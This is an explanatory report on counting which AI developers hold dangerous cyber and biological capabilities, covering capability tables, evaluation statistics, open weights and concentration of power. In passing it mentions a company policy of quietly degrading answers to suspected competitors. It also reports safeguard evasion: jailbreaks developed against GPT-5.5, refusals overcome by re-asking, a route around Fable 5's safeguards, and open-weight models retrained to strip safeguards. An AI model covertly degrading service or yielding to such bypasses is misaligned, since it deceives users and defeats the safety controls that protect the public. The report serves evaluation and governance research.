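# Measuring how many AI developers hold dangerous capabilities

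## Why the number of developers with a dangerous capability matters

Some AI capabilities could contribute to severe harm. A model might break into a company's computer network without human help, or coach a novice through work on a biological weapon. One or two companies tend to reach such a capability first, and others follow. How many have it at a given time matters in practice for AI governance, the field concerned with how governments, companies and others steer the technology. If the number is small, a regulator may be able to monitor the capability by watching only those organisations.

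In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, by having it attack a simulated company network. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple and Microsoft, could use it for defensive work, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

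That same summer the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and on 27 July it put the model's trained parameters, or weights, online for anyone to download. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already tested the model on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

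By December the best downloadable models had become better at cyberattacks, though they still trailed the best closed models by about as many months as before. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model, whose weights had been public since November, with a June model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that on one of the new test networks Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. That difference is too small to rank the models, and none of the test networks had human defenders. Still, two developers now had roughly the same capability, and Moonshot could no longer control who used its model because the weights were public.

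### What it means to hold a capability

A developer is an organisation that trains a model, such as Anthropic or Moonshot. A bank that uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software is not a developer. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. Mythos Preview is a closed model, which people can use only through Anthropic or through cloud companies that offer it on Anthropic's terms.

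A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, more narrowly defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model, because a state laboratory and a novice face different constraints. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing the multi-stage work at the bench. Writing the protocol and doing the work are separate capabilities, so anyone counting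 developers has to say which one they mean.

Researchers usually test for a capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ExploitBench, for example, has 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Simulated networks called cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones, instead test models on one long task. To decide whether a developer has the capability, someone must choose a cutoff, the minimum score or success rate that counts as having it. A developer with at least one model that reaches the cutoff is a holder.

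Which developers count as holders of a dangerous capability depends on the test and the cutoff. If completing one run in ten on The Last Ones is enough, Moonshot became a holder in July. If the cutoff is five in ten, it did not, and Anthropic would not have become one in April either, because Mythos Preview completed three in ten. On ExploitBench, the most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Moonshot's Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

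A capability table records the answers for many developers, with a row for each developer and a column for each capability. A cell holds a 1 if the developer has the capability, a 0 if it does not, and a blank if nobody knows. The column for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has all three. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, so OpenAI gets a 1. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed there, so Moonshot gets a 0. Mythos 5 also failed, but Anthropic has since released stronger models. At the start of December, AISI expected to test other companies' leading models but had not yet done so, so a careful compiler would leave the cells for Anthropic and Google blank.

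Developers' own tests sometimes leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Such results don't justify counting a company as either having the capability or lacking it.

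### Four meanings of "concentrated"

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI is concentrated. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* attributes this to the vagueness of the word, and separates concentration in developing models, in providing them as a service, and in controlling what they do. For dangerous capabilities, it helps to split development into the ability to build a model and possession of one, since an organisation may be able to build a model that it has not built. The four categories are then ability to build, possession, provision and use.

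The relevant evidence for who could build the capability if they tried is computing power, staff and money, together with how long other developers have taken to catch up. Even a correct count of those who already have the capability can miss others who could build it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that until the late 1970s probably only four governments had the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Then staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and published it.

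A capability table records possession, meaning which developers have the capability today. Test results are direct evidence of this, and where nobody ran the test, statistical estimates from other scores can fill some of the gaps. Access to unreleased models also matters, because a developer has the capability before it publishes the model. Anthropic, for example, had been finding software flaws with Mythos Preview for weeks before it announced the model.

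Provision refers to how many organisations offer access. Lists of hosting companies and usage data help measure it, but test scores do not. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day its sole developer, Moonshot, published the weights.

Use concerns who can get the dangerous behaviour out of a model, which may be far fewer people than have an account. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two products, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, that are the same underlying model. Vetted organisations get Mythos, while everyone else can have Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in cybersecurity and biology. Estimating how many people can use the capability requires the access rules and some evidence of how well the safeguards hold. Scores from ordinary capability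 tests are evidence about possession rather than use, because UK AISI and CAISI switch off the safeguards of closed US models to measure the most a model can do.

A commenter on the essay objected that whoever controls development or hosting can cut everyone else off, and so ultimately holds control. The essay's author replied that companies depend on their customers and are bound by contracts, much as Amazon does not seize the servers it rents out. The author conceded, however, that control might prove more centralised than it looked. The commenter seems to be right about closed models, as the events of June 2026 suggest. The objection does not hold for open-weight models, because nobody can cut off a person who already has a copy.

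### The case for few holders

If only three developers hold a capability and all of them keep their models closed, inspectors have three places to visit. A duty to report misuse applies to three companies, and an access rule for those companies covers nearly everyone who could use the capability.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone, which it did that night. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

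Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, no order to the company could have withdrawn the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, automatic screening of requests and banning users all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. A published model still has any training it was given to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have specifically retrained to disable safeguards.

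Some controls remain after a developer publishes a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the main ones as customer checks and usage monitoring by the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them. These controls are of some use for a model of Kimi K3's size. The download is 1.56 terabytes, so most people will have to rent the model from a host, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it. But an attacker with enough hardware doesn't need a host and is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. A count of holders should therefore mark which ones have published their weights, because six closed holders are easier to oversee than two holders if one of the two is open.

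There is also a more general argument for wanting the number small. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine N agents who can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them mean well, but each judges the step with some independent error, and it happens if even one of them thinks it a good idea. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

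P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, each agent has about a 16% chance of making a particular mistake. The chance that at least one agent makes it rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous capability fits this pattern well, since a single release is enough to make the capability available to others and no one can take it back.

The assumption that fits AI developers least well is that every agent has the same p. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, K3 and K3.1 Pro, while Anthropic would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. If each developer has its own p, the chance of at least one release is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, and the largest p affects it most. The number of developers with the capability therefore matters, but which developers they are can matter much more. Nine developers at 1% each give a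 chance of just under 9%, and adding a tenth at 90% raises it to 91%.

### The case against

When only a few organisations hold a capability, it also gives them power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks it is a mistake to centralise access in the name of safety, because a handful of private companies then decide who may work on the most advanced models and what research they may pursue. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

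He also argues that wider access would improve safety, because mistakes come to light when many capable people can look for them, and universities now have little access to the most advanced systems. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding and large-scale computing, where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a company. His proposal stops well short of publishing everything, and he disclaims "openness at all costs". Outside researchers could study a closed model under supervision without adding to the number of holders, but a commons that trained its own frontier model would be a new holder.

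Concentration also gives governments power, and the June directive shows the drawback. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the order was prompted by a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the same method could draw similar abilities out of other public models that faced no such controls. Some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute over military uses of its models. Whatever the motive, one department took a product with what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions" of users offline in an evening. It could do this because it had few companies to deal with, which is also why a few holders are easy to oversee.

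Counting developers will not settle whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger. If three developers hold a capability, someone worried about misuse concludes that there is still time to act, while someone worried about power concludes that three companies have too much of it. They can agree on the number and how it is likely to change, but disagree about how bad each outcome would be and how far to trust the people who would do the overseeing. Good measurements can at least keep them from arguing about different things by distinguishing who has and uses a capability, which mostly determines the risk of misuse, from who can build it and who grants access, which Konwinski's complaint is largely about.

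### From evidence to a decision

A monitor that acts on a count must first infer the entries in the capability table from evidence such as test results, computing data or a look at unreleased models. Adding up the 1s in a column gives a capability's prevalence, the number of developers that hold it. Adding up the 1s in a row gives a developer's breadth, the number of listed capabilities it holds. More elaborate methods use the whole table to rank developers or capabilities. The monitor then uses the results to decide whom to watch.

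A mistake in compiling the data carries through to monitoring. If someone compiling the Zero Energy column treats blanks as zeros, they will get a prevalence of one developer, and a monitor who trusts that figure will watch only OpenAI. If Anthropic and Google also have models with the capability, the monitor will be watching only one of the three developers that have it.

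## Deciding from test results which developer has which capability

To fill in a cell of the capability table, the compiler must define the capability, choose a test for it, choose which of the developer's models to run, and set a computing limit for each attempt and a passing score. The compiler then credits the developer with its best model's result. Any of these choices can turn a 1 into a 0, as Anthropic's cell for autonomous network attack in the spring of 2026 shows.

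### Filling in one cell

"Cyberattack" is too broad a column name. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. It concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Putting both skills in one column would hide that difference. A more precise name for the capability in this example is "taking over a small, poorly defended company network without human help, starting from a foothold inside it".

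The test is The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range with a network of around 20 machines in four sections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the model starts without login details, looks for weaknesses, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and reaches a protected database. TechInformed adds that the steps are checkpoints of unequal size, and that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 16 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

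This network has no staff or software to remove an intruder, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. A pass is evidence of what a model can do on networks like this one, and AISI does not claim that the result carries over to well-defended networks.

The result also depends on which model is tested, and Anthropic had several that spring. According to AISI, Claude Opus 4.6, from February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. If AISI had tested only Opus 4.6, Anthropic's cell would have been 0.

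Even the name "Mythos Preview" referred to two versions of the model. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint (a version saved during training) that was clearly weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the checkpoint they had figures for.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. The last choice is the cutoff. If it is one complete takeover in ten attempts, Anthropic gets a 1, because Mythos Preview managed three. OpenAI also gets a 1 from the end of April, when GPT-5.5 managed two in ten. After that result, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed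 that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten attempts for a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and three in ten for GPT-5.5. Neither company's cell changes, because both had already passed. AISI also has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had solved it in April, but the newer checkpoint solved it in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's cell in that column therefore went from 0 to 1, although the company had not announced a new model.

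Crediting a developer with its best model makes a 1 easier to establish than a 0, because a 1 needs only one passing model, while a 0 requires every strong model the developer has to fail, including any it has not released. It also slightly favours companies with many models. If a developer has five models that each succeed only 2% of the time, and a tester gives each one ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%, compared with 18% for a developer with a single model of the same quality.

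### What ten attempts can establish

Suppose a model has the same probability p of completing the range on every attempt, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Statisticians turn this into an exact 95% interval, the range of values of p that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. These come to about 7% and 65%.

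With no successes, the lower end of the interval is zero, and the formula for the upper end simplifies to (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.31. A model that fails all ten attempts could therefore have a true success rate of nearly one in three.

| Model | Range | Full solves | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
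| GPT-5.5, first result | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The count in the last row comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It is the only result in the table that establishes a true rate above 50%. Six out of ten is not enough, because a model with a true rate of 30% could produce it.

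The intervals are also too wide to rank most of these models. Mythos Preview rose from three solves to six between checkpoints. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be about 37% under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower and its scores on other benchmarks are better reasons to think it is stronger.

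A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If the cutoff is only that a model can do the task at all, one genuine success is enough to meet it, so Kimi K3 met it with a single solve. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and someone who can rent more computing can keep trying.

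More attempts would help. To rule out a true rate above 5% by the same standard, a tester needs 72 failures in a row. According to AISI, one run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100 and $3,300 respectively. Newer models may cost more to run, and the runs take staff time, but these sums are small for a result that might decide whom a government monitors.

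Extra runs on one range cannot make up for having few ranges, because the interval covers only chance variation between attempts on the same network. A model might get stuck every time on one unusual machine and still do well on most other networks. Something similar happened in April, when Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower. AISI found that the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

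### Where the results come from

Government institutes produce the most comparable results, because they can test different companies' models on the same range with the same token limit. They can also get closed models with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders usually cannot. By August 2026, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. Two or three of these models may come from the same company, so they have to be sorted by developer before the count can go in the table.

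The institutes test few models, though, and sometimes cannot test them fully. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and their overall cyber score for the model came from ExploitBench alone. Other government results are hard to attribute to particular developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, but its charts follow the best model to date, so they show only that at least one developer has the capability.

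Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, runs a non-governmental project that covers more developers, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It publishes updates in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. When Concordia launched the platform in late 2025, it ran the same benchmarks on models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The benchmarks cover four domains: cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside human control. Over the preceding year, the highest score on a test of cyberattack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0 out of 100. The highest score on Cybench, a set of 40 practical hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols.

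Concordia AI combines capability and safety in a single risk index for each domain. In the first edition, the highest index recorded so far rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. A second version of the platform came out on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

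The risk index is the wrong number to use for a capability table. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were among the most capable in the first edition, but their risk indices were consistently low because they also refused more harmful requests. Recording a low index as a 0 would leave out two of the developers most likely to have the capabilities. The separate capability scores are more useful, particularly for developers that no government has tested. However, many of the benchmarks are short questions or self-contained puzzles, and a model can do well on those without being able to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

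Companies also make declarations about their own models. Many have safety policies in which they name capability thresholds and promise extra precautions once a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies with such thresholds, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

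When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026, it stated that the model met the threshold for "Critical", its highest cyber level. A model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them at every level of severity, without human help, or invent and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, had said only that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, so the correct entry at that point was a blank.

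Outside evidence for that rating is mixed. The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's later result on Zero Energy fits OpenAI's rating better, since that network has stronger security controls and no planted route. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much protection makes a target "hardened", so it is unclear how far the two findings conflict.

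A company's declaration is useful evidence. OpenAI sees more of its models than any outsider does, and it had to pause some of its own work on Astra after the August finding. But declarations alone cannot fill a column, because each company has its own scale. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for one cyber level without reaching the level itself. At about the same time, Anthropic tested its models for cyber skills but had no formal threshold for them. A column headed "Critical" would have an entry for one developer and nothing comparable for the rest. It is safer to use a declaration as a reason to look for test results, and to fill in the cell from those.

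### Blanks and zeros

Companies differ greatly in what they test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers disclosed about dangerous-capability tests on models from 2025.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tested | Tested | Tested |
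| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tested, no method given | Tested | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Tested | Tested | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"AI research" here means a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers on its own, which could speed up the development of further models. Five of the eight companies disclosed no tests for it. Treating those five as lacking the capability would imply that at most three developers could have it, even though none of the five reported a negative result.

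Two developers marked "tested" in the same column may have passed or failed quite different tests. Anthropic's biology tests included long multi-stage tasks and an attempt to get round the screening that companies use when they sell synthetic DNA. xAI used question sets on dual-use knowledge.

Companies without published tests can still have capable models. AISI has since tested newer models from two of the three Chinese companies in the table. On its narrow cyber tasks, which each cover one skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. These results don't fill the table's blanks, which are for older models, but they make it hard to treat a lack of published tests as a sign that a company's models are weak.

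Risk assessment was still uneven in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for it, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The gaps in test results therefore cluster by company and, to a large extent, by country. If someone compiling a table fills those gaps with zeros, dangerous capabilities will appear concentrated in three American companies partly because those companies test for them.

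Some zeros do record real failures. In CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, models carry out attacks with many stages, and several developers have published comparable scores. Epoch AI collected success rates of 36.7% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 0% for both Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Zeros also go out of date, as Anthropic's did on Zero Energy. Once Google trains a model stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's cell should go back to blank too. A 1 lasts longer, because a developer that has built a capable model normally still has it. Each entry therefore needs a date and the name of the model, so later readers can see which zeros are out of date.

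### Tests that hide ability and tests that inflate it

A model may fail a test because the tester did not draw out its full ability, which takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing. Evaluators call this work elicitation. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 fully solves five of the six longest tasks. AISI found that without the cap it also solves the sixth on every attempt. If the cutoff is reliable success, removing the cap alone would change the cell for that sixth task from 0 to 1.

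Elicitation is probably a larger problem for some developers than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff who know how to get the most from their own models. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with months to work on a downloaded model may get more out of it than AISI did.

Unclear instructions can also lower scores. CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 past software flaws, gives a model the description of a flaw and has it write code that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if patching that flaw prevents it. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are close to the maximum and that their scores understate this, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic found that such models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

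Refusals can also hide ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester with only the public versions might find Astra less useful for an attack, although it is far more capable. Testers can sometimes get past refusals. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers got past this by asking again. Evaluators should therefore count a refused task as untested when deciding whether a developer has a capability.

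Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. The best known is contamination, where the model's training data included the test items or their solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are public. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology firm's analysis of the model, it scored 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Contamination could explain the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and a model can learn a lot about one piece of software without having seen the answers. Either way, the 39% score is the better guide to how Astra would do against a newly discovered flaw.

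Scoring rules can inflate results too, above all through the number of tries. For its own cyber ranges OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while AISI reports the average over single attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts works is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%

The same model could therefore appear with a score of 10% in one source and about 81% in another. Both figures are legitimate, and the second may better represent an attacker who can try many targets. But anyone who puts both kinds of score in one column will find differences between developers that come only from the scoring method.

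These errors do not cancel out. Contamination mostly affects old public benchmarks, so a developer with a well-known benchmark score and no independent test is likely to look too strong. Weak elicitation mostly affects models that an outsider tests in a hurry, so a developer whose model had a single quick outside evaluation is likely to look too weak. When two tests of the same capability give different results, the one with new tasks and a generous budget deserves more trust.

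### Developers missing from the rows

A table can also leave out a developer. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine companies but not Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a few weeks after the index appeared. Anyone who took their list of developers from the index would have missed the first holder to publish its weights. Firms that retrain other developers' models can also be left out. If a company trains Kimi K3 further on cyberattack and the result passes a test that Moonshot's own version fails, the company should have its own row.

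Lists of developers have their largest gap in biology, because most start from companies that make general-purpose models, while some of the relevant systems are specialised tools from much smaller laboratories. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, came from a university laboratory in Seattle. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released with its weights in 2025, works with DNA sequences in roughly the way a chatbot works with sentences. Researchers at Arc and Stanford have used models of the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and Arc left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. Even so, designing a working virus belongs in any serious list of biological capabilities.

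The usual biology tests cannot detect dangerous capabilities in a model that only handles DNA, because they consist of questions in English about laboratory protocols or virology. A row for the Arc Institute would therefore be blank under the table's existing columns. The table would need new columns for abilities such as designing a protein with a given function or a working genome. Filling those in takes laboratory experiments, which are slow and, for the most worrying designs, too dangerous to carry out. Evaluators would have to rely on safer stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria.

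Some capabilities may require a combination of systems. For example, a general-purpose model can operate a specialised tool, choose among its outputs and explain the laboratory steps to a novice, which neither system could do alone. If the tool's weights are public, every developer with a good enough general model can combine the two. The tester should then run each general model with the tool attached and record the result under the model's developer, noting which tool it used. Otherwise the biology column may list three developers when a dozen could pass the same test by adding the public tool.

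## Estimating capabilities that were never tested

Most cells in a capability table start out blank because nobody runs every test on every model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have held 6,802, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Their method for comparing models tested on different benchmarks also predicts a score for each empty cell.

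### One number per model, two per benchmark

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how fast the expected score rises with ability. It is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

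On a benchmark with slope a = 1.5 and difficulty D = 1, a model with capability C = 2 has a(C − D) = 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, its expected score is 1/1.22, or 82%. For a model with C = 0.5, a(C − D) is −0.75 and the expected score is 32%. If the stronger model has never taken a harder benchmark with the same slope and D = 3, its expected score there, 18%, can be used in place of the missing result.

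Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from the benchmark scores. Their program started with every model equal and every benchmark equal, then adjusted all the values together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores were as small as possible. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to zero.

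The fit depends on overlap between the sets of models that took each test. If only weak models have taken a test, their low scores could be due to a hard test or to the models' weakness. Models that have also taken other tests help separate these explanations, which is why Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The approach comes from item response theory, which testing specialists use to compare people on questions of differing difficulty. UK AISI and CAISI use a similar method only for cyber tasks. On their scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 10% chance to 53%.

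### The Epoch index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these estimates, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and other work, and a model needs results on at least four to get an index score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

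The uncertainty bands are wide compared with the gaps between developers. Epoch AI gave these values in May 2026 for one leading model from each of seven developers:

| Developer and model | Epoch index | Uncertainty band |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
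| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 147.0 to 159.1 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 |

All seven bands include 156. This overlap probably overstates the uncertainty about how the models rank, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the estimates for every model that took it in the same direction. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each number and narrows it as scores come in. Epoch considers the new bands better justified, and users can now compare two models directly.

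New data can shift a model's index value even if nobody has tested that model again, so a prediction of an untested capability based on the index needs a date. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, predictions for those developers will tend to be too high.

### The cyber version

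The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it provides little direct evidence about hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* (ECI is its abbreviation for the index) describes a separate fit for the cyber version, with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. It repeats the calculation 2,000 times on resampled data and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the estimates. A model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, because scores near either end reveal little about its ability.

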